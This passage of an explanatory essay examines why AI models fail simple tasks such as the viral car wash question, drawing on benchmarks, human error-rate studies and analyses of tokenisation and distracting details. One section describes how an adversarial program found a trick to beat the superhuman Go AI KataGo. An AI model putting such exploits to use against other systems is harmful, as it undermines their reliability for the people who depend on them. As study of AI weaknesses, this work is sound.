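A correct answer can also mislead. A model may answer "drive" because it takes into account where the car must be, or because it recommends driving whenever a question mentions a car. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by asking each question in two versions. In one version the user wants to wash the car, and in the other to buy a gift card at the car wash. The distance is the same, but buying a gift card doesn't require the car, so a model that takes into account where the car must be should switch to "walk".

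Their measure, selectivity, is the difference between two probabilities:

*S* = P(drive, when the trip requires the car) − P(drive, when it does not)

A model that always changes its answer correctly scores 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always recommends driving scores 1 − 1 = 0, even though it would get 100% on the original question. One that always recommends walking also scores 0.

Li and colleagues built a benchmark called CORE-100 on this principle. It has 100 everyday scenarios, each with a requirement that the user never states. The two versions of a scenario differ by a word or two. In one pair, a couch becomes a lamp, which a person can carry. "Drive" in the formula stands for whichever option the hidden requirement calls for, since the requirement is not always about a car. Ten models each answered every version seven times, choosing between two options. Li and colleagues fixed the scenarios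 and the main analysis before collecting the answers.

| | Chooses the demanding option when the requirement applies | Chooses it when the requirement does not apply | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |

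Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time the requirement applied, so it would come first on an ordinary test. But it chose the demanding option in 18% of cases where the requirement did not apply, which put it fourth among the ten models. All ten made this error more often than they overlooked a real requirement. The viral question cannot be used to detect this error, because the requirement always applies to it.

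The human score is probably a little high, because Li and colleagues calculated it from the same ratings they used to choose the scenarios. Volunteers rated 141 candidate scenarios, and the researchers kept only those on which at least four of the five raters for each version agreed. New raters would probably do somewhat worse, so it is hard to say whether Claude or Gemini is really less selective than people. DeepSeek's small lead over the raters also means little, since the margin of error on its score runs from 0.82 to 0.92. GPT-5.4 is so far behind the raters that the selection of scenarios probably does not explain the whole gap.

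Selectivity also counts both kinds of mistake equally, though one is often worse. Someone who walks to the car wash to get their car washed has wasted the trip, while someone who drives 50 metres to buy a gift card still gets the card. A user might therefore reasonably prefer a model that is too cautious and recommends driving when walking would do. The paired test is useful mainly for showing whether a model's answer depends on whether the car is needed. To judge the consequences of its mistakes, it is better to look at the two error rates separately.

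It also casts doubt on some apparent fixes. Li and colleagues tested four models with three sets of instructions, one of which asked the model to break the goal into steps, much as Jo's format does. Only one of the 12 combinations improved selectivity by an amount that survived their statistical correction, and that amount was just 0.04. In a separate trial, they told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most important object or place was unavailable. Its accuracy hardly changed when the requirement applied, but it chose the demanding option 31 percentage points more often when the requirement did not apply. Jo never asked Claude about a trip that did not need the car, so Jo's format may have succeeded partly by pushing Claude towards driving in general. Claude's descriptions of the task suggest that this was not the only reason, but only a paired test could confirm that.

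Graders can be biased in the same way. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mark answers and told it which requirement each scenario was about. In the versions where that requirement had been removed, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. It made no mistakes when given only the question, the right answer and the model's reply.

### Vary the distance

If a model really treated the car's presence as a requirement, the distance would not matter, and it would recommend driving to a car wash 10 metres away as firmly as to one 10 kilometres away. Li and colleagues tested this on seven open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download and run. With such a model, researchers can read off the probability it gives to each possible next word, without waiting for it to choose one. They calculated a score from the probabilities of the two answers:

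*s* = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score means the model favours walking. A score of +4.9, for instance, means odds of about 134 to 1. They computed *s* for the car wash at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

| Model | Score for coffee, 10 m away | Score for the car wash, 10 m away | First tested distance at which it favours driving for coffee | The same for the car wash |
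|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

For both trips, the preference for walking fades as the distance grows. The two curves have much the same shape, but the car wash curve sits lower. So the models do treat washing a car as a reason to drive, but they weigh it against the short distance when that reason alone should settle the matter. Six of the seven models favour driving to the car wash only once it is somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away. Li and colleagues found the same pattern for a petrol station and a tyre shop.

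GPT-OSS-120B favours driving at every distance, which would make it look like the only model that understands the viral question, but its curve slopes down like the others'. It gets the answer right because its preference for walking is weak even when the destination is a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small shift is enough to make it favour driving.

The models in this experiment had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so the results show their immediate inclination. That may be why GPT-OSS-120B correctly favoured driving in all six wordings here but was right in only one of ten runs of Opper's test, where it had to give reasons. The seven models are also smaller than the leading commercial ones, whose probabilities Li and colleagues could not examine in this way. Weighing reasons can work well enough if the important one gets enough weight. In a similar experiment about carrying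 a heavy purchase home, four of six models made the right choice at every distance, although their curves also sloped with distance.

### Questions designed to catch models

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) reported much worse results on a larger set of questions. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out, such as moving water with a slotted spoon or using a lighter 50 metres under water. Each request includes numbers that invite a calculation. A model passes if it points out the problem and does not give a plan anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, at 54.8%, and eight of the 12 models scored below 30%. Scores were lower when requests included more irrelevant numbers.

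Wu and colleagues tried each candidate question on a strong model, kept those it failed, and had a model rewrite the ones it passed to hide the problem better. They say they designed the benchmark to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often the failures happen in everyday use. Their results therefore don't show that the best models fail half of all such questions. Results can also depend a lot on the choice of questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, had the highest selectivity on CORE-100 but came tenth of 12 on SaliTrap, with 14.4%.

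Wu and colleagues also argue that the models have the necessary common sense but fail to use it. They took cases in which four models had noticed the problem but gone along with the request anyway, and asked them about the same facts without the distracting task. The models answered correctly more than 90% of the time. But they had already shown that they saw the problem in these cases, so the result is weak evidence about the more common case, in which a model never mentions it.

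Jo has better evidence on the car wash question itself. After each wrong answer, Jo asked Claude how the car would get washed if its owner was walking. In the condition without extra instructions, Claude corrected itself 95% of the time. The follow-up question is a strong hint, but a model that didn't know a car must be at the car wash could not have made much use of it.

### Newer models and where the weakness lies

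Models have become better at the original question, though the evidence is thin. After its February test, Opper set up a website where users can put a question to several models at once. In one poll there, Opper's *I want to wash my car*, all six models recommended driving. In another, Opper recorded five of six recommending it, including GPT-5.2, which had failed all ten runs in February. But each model answered only once, and Sonar Pro referred to the "car wash test" by name and described the mistake that other models make, so the question was no longer new to it.

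Some models still failed when the wording was less familiar. When a user reworded the question as a five-minute walk in Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, GPT-5.4 recommended walking, while three other models recommended taking the car. In May 2026, chorrocks's *The Carwash Test, Part II* tried a version of the question on a dozen systems, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, and reported that most still failed. The systematic tests only cover models that were available in July 2026, and there are no published results for the models of autumn 2026. Even if those models all answer "drive", it will not mean much unless they can also handle new scenarios in which the requirement only sometimes applies.

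The kind of scenario matters too. Before CORE-100, Li and colleagues gave 14 models 142 questions with hidden requirements of five kinds. The models answered 84% correctly overall, but only 61.5% when some object had to be at the destination, as the car must be at the car wash. For the other kinds, such as a shop that does not offer the service or a step that the user has missed, the averages ranged from 82% to 93%.

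CORE-100 confirmed the pattern with more careful questions. Pooled over the ten models, accuracy was 73% when an object had to be present and at least 92% for every other kind of requirement. GPT-5.4 scored 47% when an object had to be present, but 100% on the other four kinds. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the models recommended driving in less than half of their answers on average. Only 16 scenarios required an object to be present, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

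So the screenshots did show a real weakness in many models of early and mid-2026, which tended to overlook that a trip required bringing an object along. But they were a poor guide to how well models handle unstated requirements in general, since the models met most of those. The weakness also doesn't seem inherent to language models, since two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got all 16 scenarios right in every run.

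## Compare the failure with human errors

More than a quarter of the people who tried the car wash question got it wrong. Calling an error silly assumes that people would not make it, which needs checking against a human baseline. Even if people fail less often than the model, their missed questions and wrong answers are worth examining, because a model can make the same kinds of mistakes as people, but more often.

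### Competence, performance and fair tests

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence (what someone knows) from performance (how they use it) in 1965, and Firestone (2020) applies the distinction to AI in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", whereas someone who speaks only English and can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge. We can't tell from a failure alone whether the knowledge is missing or just wasn't used.

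Psychologists who study babies and animals often face this problem. Babies seem to know that unsupported objects fall, because they stare longer at an object that appears to float than at one resting on a surface, as though surprised. When they drop their toys, the reason may be poor control of their hands rather than ignorance of gravity. Allowing for such obstacles can also provide evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers never start to speak, but this may be because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

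Removing the suspected obstacle and testing again works for AI too. Firestone suggests giving machines the limitations people have, giving people the limitations machines have, or adapting the task to each. For example, an image classifier may have to choose from a fixed list of labels while people can answer however they like, so a fair test would restrict people to the same list.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024) extend the argument to language models in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. They think researchers readily accept that a model can pass a test without competence, but forget that it can fail a test despite having it. In one of their cases, researchers had reported that people did better than language models on sentences with nested clauses, where the verb must agree with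 a distant subject. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When the psychologist Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few worked examples first, the models did as well as people or better.

The format of the answer can matter just as much. A researcher can ask a model which of two sentences is better English, or can check which sentence the model gives the higher probability. The model often shows a better grasp of grammar in its probabilities than in its answers. A model may also need time to write out its reasoning, just as a student may need pen and paper for a problem they can't solve in their head.

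A fair comparison gives people and models the same instructions, practice, tools and way of answering, and comparable time. An unfair comparison can favor either side. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that human participants often get practice trials and attention checks that models do not. But many memory tests for language models leave the material in view, which makes them much easier than the human versions.

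Defining competence as what a system could do under ideal conditions risks excusing any failure, because the system's defenders can always say that the conditions were not ideal. For example, models had matched people on letter analogies such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but they did much worse when Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to draw analogies. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly unless they can run code. This reply may defend the models' ability to draw analogies, but it concedes that they count badly without code, and an educated adult can do both. Such an explanation is most convincing when it correctly predicts in advance which change will make the failure disappear.

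Sometimes we also want to know about a model's performance rather than its competence. A company that will use a model without code or worked examples should care how it performs without them. But what the model can do with reasonable help usually tells us more about how far AI is from human level.

### How often people fail easy tasks

People make mistakes on simple tasks at fairly steady rates. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* pooled results from 84 papers and found that people who typed data into research databases got 0.29% of the fields wrong. When two people entered the same data and someone resolved the differences, the error rate was 0.14%. Staff who first had to find the information in medical records had an error rate of 6.57%. Rates between 1% and 5% are common for steps that take a little thought, such as doing a calculation or writing a line of code.

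*Hitting the Wall* (Panko, 1996) describes an exercise, designed to be easy, in which 72 business students built a spreadsheet to calculate a bid for building a wall. They got only 1.7% of the cells wrong, but 38% of the spreadsheets contained an error. A model that gets one easy step in a hundred wrong is therefore not doing badly by human standards, though it may make different kinds of mistakes.

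Most of those human errors are probably slips, which people would correct if someone pointed them out. Others are systematic. For example, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) mention in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* that people who can state the rule for telling odd numbers from even ones often mistake 798 for an odd number. Many of those who get it right still say that 798 is "less even" than 400.

Studdiford and Lupyan gave 142 people and 46 language models short questions about everyday events. In one, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader must say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. People answered 71% of all the questions correctly. They often got this one wrong, but did very well when the soup was on the stove. Carelessness alone doesn't explain the errors, because people in a second group tended to repeat their mistakes, and even justify them, when they saw the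 missed questions again later in the session.

Many of the models went wrong in similar places. Google's gemma-4-12b, which got only 61% right, had the results that best matched people's. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 got 90% and 87%, well above the human score, but their results were less like people's. Critics of language models emphasize their sensitivity to irrelevant details, such as the smaller kiwis in Mitchell's example. Studdiford and Lupyan reply that people's answers change in the same way. Their questions are a little contrived, and some participants may have assumed that nobody would mention the stove unless it mattered. But sensitivity to wording cannot by itself distinguish machines from people.

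Some human errors are so reliable that psychologists use them in standard experiments. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a printed word, and they do worse when the word names a different colour. In a false-memory task, people study a list of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "tired", and later say they saw "sleep", which was not on the list. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected results from both tasks for *CogBattery*, a comparison of models with people. Accuracy on the Stroop task fell from 97.6% to 92.5% when the word and colour conflicted. People wrongly recognised 76.5% of the related words that had not been on their lists, and a group that received a warning did only about five percentage points better.

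Psychologists treat the second result as a clue to how memory works, not as evidence that people have no memory. An odd error by a model may likewise be better evidence of how the model works than of the limits of its ability.

### Which items do people and machines miss?

Two systems can have the same error rate and still fail on entirely different questions. Error consistency, a measure that Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced in *Beyond accuracy*, captures this. It counts how often two observers are both right or both wrong on the same item, then corrects for the agreement that their accuracies would produce by chance. If the observers have accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, the expected agreement is

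*c*ₑₓₚ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

and, with observed agreement *c*ₒᵦₛ, the error consistency is

κ = (*c*ₒᵦₛ − *c*ₑₓₚ) / (1 − *c*ₑₓₚ).

Suppose a person and a model each label 100 pictures and each get 80 right. By chance alone they should agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the pictures. If they share ten of their 20 misses, both are wrong on ten pictures and both are right on 70, so they agree on 80%. Then κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.375. It would be 1 if they shared all 20 misses, 0 if they shared four, and −0.25 if they shared none.

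Geirhos and colleagues compared people with convolutional networks, then the standard programs for recognising images. On line drawings, the average κ was 0.32 between pairs of people, 0.55 between pairs of networks, and close to zero between networks and people. Agreement between networks and people was also close to zero on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. More accurate networks did not agree with people any better. The figure of 0.32 shows that even two people mostly miss different pictures, so to make human-like errors, a model only needs to agree with people about as well as they agree with each other, not reach a κ of 1.

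Newer systems come closer. *LAION-C* (2025), which tested a range of models on distorted images, reported values between 0.15 and 0.45. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes that ten people had identified in earlier research. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people, but only four of these, led by Claude Opus 4.6, were as consistent with people as people were with one another. The other 30 typically reached about 78% of that level. Geirhos and colleagues had found almost no agreement on images other than silhouettes, so the two results don't measure progress on the same test. Still, highly accurate models can evidently make human-like errors, though they usually don't.

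Error consistency can miss silly failures. If people get every item right, the expected and observed agreement both equal the model's accuracy, and κ is 0 whichever items the model gets wrong. The measure therefore only works on tasks hard enough for people to make some mistakes. It also ignores what the wrong answers were. If a person mistakes a cat for a dog and a model mistakes the same cat for a clock, that counts as agreement.

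### What the wrong answers have in common

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) examined the wrong answers themselves. They used puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, each of which shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Because solvers fill in their answer cell by cell, they can go wrong in many ways, and a mistake may reveal which rule they used instead.

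For each puzzle, LeGris and colleagues started with a short program that applied the correct rule. They gave a language model the puzzle, the program and somebody's wrong answer, and asked it to change a few lines so that the program would produce that answer. They ran each altered program and kept it only if its output matched the wrong answer exactly, so the fit of each explanation did not depend on the language model's judgment.

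The method reproduced 49% of people's wrong answers, after the researchers had removed those that looked like procedural mistakes. In one puzzle, solvers should colour every shape blue except the least common one, which should be red. A frequent mistake was to colour the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third. About a fifth of the reproduced human errors came from rules like this, which fitted only some of the examples.

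The tests also included two reasoning models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of effort and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. People solve about 60% of the same puzzles on their first try.

| Model | Puzzles solved | Wrong answers the method reproduced | How much shorter the programs behind errors were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 51% | 12% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72% | 54% | 19% |
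| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25% | 63% | 29% |

The last column shows oversimplification. The method tends to shorten programs for any answer, so LeGris and colleagues also ran it on correct answers and measured how much shorter the programs for errors were. The programs for people's errors were about 14 percentage points shorter, though on a larger set of puzzles than the one used for the models. GPT-OSS simplified more at lower effort. For both people and models, the most common mistake was to make part of the answer depend on the wrong feature, such as a shape's position instead of its rarity. LeGris and colleagues think both may settle for the first rule that seems good enough.

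LeGris and colleagues found that AI systems' errors became harder to tell from people's as the systems overtook people at solving the puzzles. They trained simple classifiers to guess from the reconstructed program whether a person or a model had made the error. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.68 to 0.77 on GPT-OSS at low and medium effort, where it solved fewer puzzles than people do. They scored 0.57 to 0.63 on the two more accurate systems, which was not reliably better than guessing.

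The result covers only the errors that the method could reproduce. The comparison between people and models used just 56 puzzles, on which all of them had failed at least once. The strangest mistakes are probably among the half of errors that no small change to the correct program could produce. A program that gives the same wrong answer as a person also may not describe how the person reached it. Even so, many errors that look random follow a simple, wrong rule, and the wrong rules that people and models use are often similar.

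### Larger models are not steadily closer to people

*CogBattery* is less reassuring. Hou and colleagues adapted 13 classic psychology experiments to text and gave them to 54 open-weight models, ranging in size from very small to 141 billion weights. They compared the results with published human data.

Models often showed the same effects as people but made far more errors. In a text version of the Stroop task, models' accuracy fell from 92.6% to 55.5% when the word conflicted with the colour label, a drop seven times as large as people's. In another test, letters appeared one at a time, and the task was to say whether each matched the letter two places earlier. Models wrongly reported a match for 33% of ordinary letters that did not match, compared with 7% for people, even though the earlier letters stayed in view.

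The gap with people on the Stroop task shrank from 32 percentage points to four among the nine models with at least 27 billion weights, but their excess of false matches in the letter task was no smaller. On seven of the 13 tasks, more than 70% of models differed from the human average by more than one standard deviation of human scores, and larger models were not consistently closer.

A model can be further from people because it makes fewer errors. In one test, participants must respond to one colour and hold back for another. When they should hold back, people respond 21% of the time. None of the nine largest models ever did, which adds to their distance from people. The tests also removed the time pressure that causes many human errors, and Hou and colleagues did not give the text versions to any people, so the human figures show roughly what people do on similar tasks, not on the same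 ones.

Differences in the models tested may explain much of the contrast with LeGris and colleagues. Only three of the 54 models in *CogBattery* reasoned before answering, and only those three did well on the letter task. LeGris and colleagues tested only reasoning models, and found that more reasoning made errors look more human. The two studies also differ in method. *CogBattery* mostly measures how often models err under each condition, while LeGris and colleagues looked for the rule that could have led to a particular wrong answer. A model can make far more errors than people and still make many of the same kind.

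*CogBattery* also tested the complaint that models are as confident when they are wrong as when they are right. On general-knowledge questions, the models were less accurate than people but reported more confidence. Their stated confidence was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.57 compared with 0.71 for people on the same scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). For 41 models, Hou and colleagues could also use the probabilities that the models gave to the two possible answers, and these scored 0.76. The probabilities therefore contained information that the models' stated confidence did not reflect. By Millière and Rathkopf's definitions, this is a failure of performance rather than competence, though that distinction doesn't help a user who sees only the stated confidence.

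### Does failing easy tasks predict failing hard ones?

The strangeness reading holds only if there is little or no relation between what people find difficult and where models fail. Schneier and Sanders write that a language model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to suggest that cabbages eat goats. If that were literally true, knowing how hard people find a question wouldn't help us predict whether a model will get it wrong.

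In an early test, Lexin Zhou and colleagues compared several families of models that predate reasoning models (*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, *Nature*, 2024). Questions that people found easy were generally easier for the models too. Yet the larger models, with more training to follow instructions, still had no range of easy questions they could be relied on to answer correctly. They were also less likely than their predecessors to avoid a question they couldn't answer, and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer.

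Later studies also found a weak relationship. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Tuck and Verma (2025) used a New York Times puzzle in which players make words from seven letters. They had results from 10,000 people for each of 58 puzzles. The correlation between how hard each word was for people and for models ranged from 0.28 to 0.42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same ranking. LeGris and colleagues found correlations of 0.30 to 0.34 for their grid puzzles. Squaring these figures suggests that an item's difficulty for people accounts for only about 8% to 18% of the variation in its difficulty for models.

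Between 83% and 91% of the human players found the words "data", "loll" and "acai", but the models missed them at least 94% of the time. Tuck and Verma suspect that models overlook words with unusual spelling even when the words are common. The players could use hints, which may have raised their scores, but that can hardly explain why so many models missed "data".

These studies compare items within a test. The evidence points to a stronger connection between tasks, as models that do worse than others on one task tend to do worse on other tasks too. When Hou and colleagues analysed the scores of their 54 models on 13 tasks, a single shared dimension accounted for 39% of the variation, compared with an average of about 8% per dimension if the tasks were unrelated. Larger models scored higher on this dimension, and earlier studies of benchmark scores had found much the same. Machine abilities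 are therefore correlated in this sense, contrary to a strong version of the strangeness reading. A model that fails easy tasks that all the others pass is probably weaker in general.

But a collection that runs from tiny models to large ones will show broad differences in ability, much as a group of children and adults would. When Hou and colleagues removed the effect of size, the shared dimension shrank to 27%. The leading systems differ much less, so among them one score is probably a poorer guide to another. The models' pattern of abilities also differs from the human one. Repeating lists of digits and matching letters had a correlation of 0.32 in people but only 0.08 in the models. Digit lists and the Stroop task, which hardly correlate in people, had a correlation of 0.44 in the models. These figures are only suggestive, because they come from a few pairs of tasks and modest samples.

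Go programs show that a system can be superb at something hard and still fail at something simple. By the early 2020s, the best ones were much stronger than any human professional. Researchers then trained another program solely to beat one of them, KataGo. The new program found a trick that did not require playing well. It let KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then gradually surrounded the ring of stones that KataGo had formed. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late. A strong amateur learned the trick and used it to beat superhuman programs without help from a computer.

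KataGo's developers then trained it on positions of this sort. Researchers also tried repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. These measures helped against the known trick, but newly trained attackers still found ways to win. So the weakness went beyond one missing pattern, but KataGo remained superhuman against opponents who played normally. An observer would have badly underestimated it from the lost games alone, and would have had no reason to suspect the weakness from its victories alone. How much such a failure matters depends heavily on whether anyone will look for it.

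### How people judge a machine's mistakes

People judge an AI's silly failures using habits they learned from judging other people. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) test whether these habits mislead people. They gave the same 414 school mathematics questions to ChatGPT 3.5 and to people. ChatGPT got 82% right and people got 67%, but the questions that people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT.

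Participants in the next experiment predicted how ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would do on a question. They expected ChatGPT to do worse on questions that people found harder, though difficulty affected these predictions only about half as much as it affected predictions about a person. They then learned whether ChatGPT had got a different question right. Failure on an easy question lowered their expectations more than failure on a hard one, and success on a hard question raised them more than success on an easy one. Both reactions would make sense for a person's results, but they were mistaken for this model on these questions.

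The same habit can make people trust AI too much. Dreyfuss and Raux offered participants a choice between human and AI answers on two sets of questions. People got 78% of the easy set right and 23% of the hard set, while the AI got 66% of each, so the best choice was people for the easy set and AI for the hard one. Participants saw the result of each of 60 choices before making a final decision. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% ended up using it for both sets. When it appeared as an anonymous "black box", only 15% did.

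They also ran an experiment with Dewey, a real chatbot for parents. Participants saw answers that other parents had rated as equally useless, but some were more understandable mistakes than others. For example, a parent who asks which car seat to buy might be told where to install one, or might get advice on baby food, which is a stranger mistake. Participants' belief in the chatbot's ability fell 80% further after the stranger mistakes than after the more understandable ones. After the stranger mistakes, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% after the more understandable ones. Yet most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so the strange errors were a poor guide to its quality.

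When ChatGPT 3.5 failed a school mathematics question, there was nothing to infer from the question's difficulty. Later studies found weak correlations, so it is usually reasonable to infer a little. Failing an easy question should count more against an AI system than failing a hard one, but much less than it would against a person.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, April 2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with this. The researchers showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents when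 the failures were on easy diagrams and 25 when they were on hard ones, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

Both findings can be right. Dreyfuss and Raux mostly measured beliefs and trust, and Anthis and colleagues also found that expectations of AI's usefulness shifted less favourably after easy failures than after hard ones, though bids did not clearly show the same pattern. Participants in the diagram study had also seen ten results in order of difficulty, along with a summary, so they could learn where the tool failed without relying on assumptions about people. Someone who sees a single screenshot has only those assumptions to rely on.

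Easy failures may have lowered bids more than hard ones did, even though the overall difference wasn't significant. The margin of error allows for a difference of up to three cents, about the effect of two additional failures. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen five easy failures bid significantly less than those who had seen five hard ones. People who followed AI more closely showed no such difference, perhaps because they already expected it to fail at simple things.

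## Find what caused the failure

Two models can misread the same clock for different reasons. One may not be able to tell where the short hand points, and the other may answer 10:10 because most clocks in advertisements show that time. Better image processing would help only the first. To find the cause, we can change one thing about the question and see whether the failure goes away. A failure may have several causes, though, so finding one doesn't rule out others.

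### Letters the model does not receive

In 2024 people kept asking chatbots how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and leading models often answered two. The trouble starts with the tokeniser, a program that cuts text into common chunks called tokens, such as short words, word endings and punctuation marks. It replaces each token with a number from a fixed list before the text reaches the model. If the tokeniser cuts "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", as it may, the model receives three numbers instead of ten letters, and nothing in the number for "berry" shows that the chunk contains two r's.

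To count the r's correctly, the model has to recall the spelling of each chunk from its training, find no r in "st", one in "raw" and two in "berry", and add them up. Training text has plenty of information about spelling, but people rarely write down how many r's a word has. A model that answers two may have recalled the double r in "berry" and missed the one in "raw". It may also be repeating familiar text, since people who ask how to spell "strawberry" probably want to know whether it has one r or two near the end.

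Writing the word as "s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y" tests the first explanation, because it makes the tokeniser separate the letters. If the model then finds three r's, the tokens probably caused the error. If it still finds two, it may have trouble counting. An obscure word makes a better test, because the question about "strawberry" is now so famous that a model may have learned the answer. In ordinary use, the model can avoid the problem by spelling the word out before counting, or by running a line of code.

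Miscounting the letters in a word is weak evidence that AGI is far off. Someone who had only ever heard English spoken would also struggle to count them, and nobody would doubt their intelligence. The model could have spelled the word out first but answered at once, which is more worrying.

### The pull of a familiar answer

In a well-known riddle, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them besides the farmer. The wolf would eat the goat and the goat would eat the cabbage if the farmer left them alone together, so the farmer needs seven crossings. If the farmer has only a goat, one crossing is enough, but some models have answered such questions with a long series of trips back and forth.

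The altered riddle shares most of its words with the original, which appears in the training text many times, usually followed by its solution. Those shared words make the opening of the standard solution very probable. Once the model has written the opening, the rest becomes more probable still. The absence of the wolf and cabbage should change the answer, but it may affect the probabilities too little. Similarly, the models that recommended walking to the car wash gave the usual advice for a short trip.

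An opinion piece in Fair Observer uses two altered versions of the river-crossing puzzle to argue that AGI is a long way off. But a model may fail these versions only because they resemble the famous original. We can test this by keeping the logic of the altered version and replacing the farmer, the boat and the animals with something unfamiliar. If the model now succeeds, the familiar wording was misleading it.

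The same method can show whether a model's successes depend on familiar wording. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes results on 360 planning tasks, such as stacking blocks in a given order. GPT-5 solved 205 of them, one more than LAMA, a conventional planning program that searches through possible moves. Researchers then scrambled the descriptions to disguise the tasks. LAMA still solved 204, but GPT-5 solved only 152, about a quarter fewer than before. A Gemini model dropped much less, from 155 to 146.

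A model can also fail because it mistakes a new situation for a familiar one. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, examined 160 recorded attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at the games of ARC-AGI-3, which come without instructions. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how the models repeatedly mistook these games for old ones such as Tetris and Pong. GPT-5.5 took one game, which was about key combinations, for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. Both models scored below 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains that AI coding agents classified the errors by comparing the models' reasoning with a written strategy for each game, so the classification may contain mistakes.

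These scores soon rose. In July 2026 ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2% for that model, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* later reported 99.9%. So language models can learn to handle these games, though they may still make the wrong comparison elsewhere. Anyone who relies on a model for an unusual case can first ask it to list how the case differs from the standard one.

### A sentence that should not matter

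School word problems rarely include numbers the solver doesn't need, so a model trained on thousands of them may learn to use every number it finds. Apple researchers tested this in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), the source of Mitchell's kiwi example. Models often subtracted the five smaller kiwis from the total, even though size didn't affect the count. Adding irrelevant details like this reduced accuracy by as much as 65%.

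Those models are now two years old, but newer ones have the same weakness on much harder problems. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with a single correct answer. A second version of each problem included a passage of about 37 words that sounded relevant but did not affect the solution. Each model answered each version five times with a request for an explanation and five times without. Another AI model graded the more than 45,000 answers, and a second grader agreed with it on 97.6% of a sample.

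The red herring reduced accuracy from about 59% to 46%. It hurt 37 of the 38 models, and the worst affected lost 27 percentage points. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points but did not make the red herring less harmful. A reader could not easily spot the damage, because the models' conclusions still followed from their stated reasoning about as often as before.

Akimitsu also had the models rate how difficult each problem looked. The red herring lowered accuracy from 67% to 49% on the quarter they rated easiest, and from 38% to 32% on the quarter they rated hardest. Accuracy had less room to fall on the hardest problems, but the red herring also eliminated a larger share of the correct answers on the easiest ones, 26% compared with 16%. A user who checks only the answers to difficult-looking questions would therefore miss the problems where accuracy fell most.

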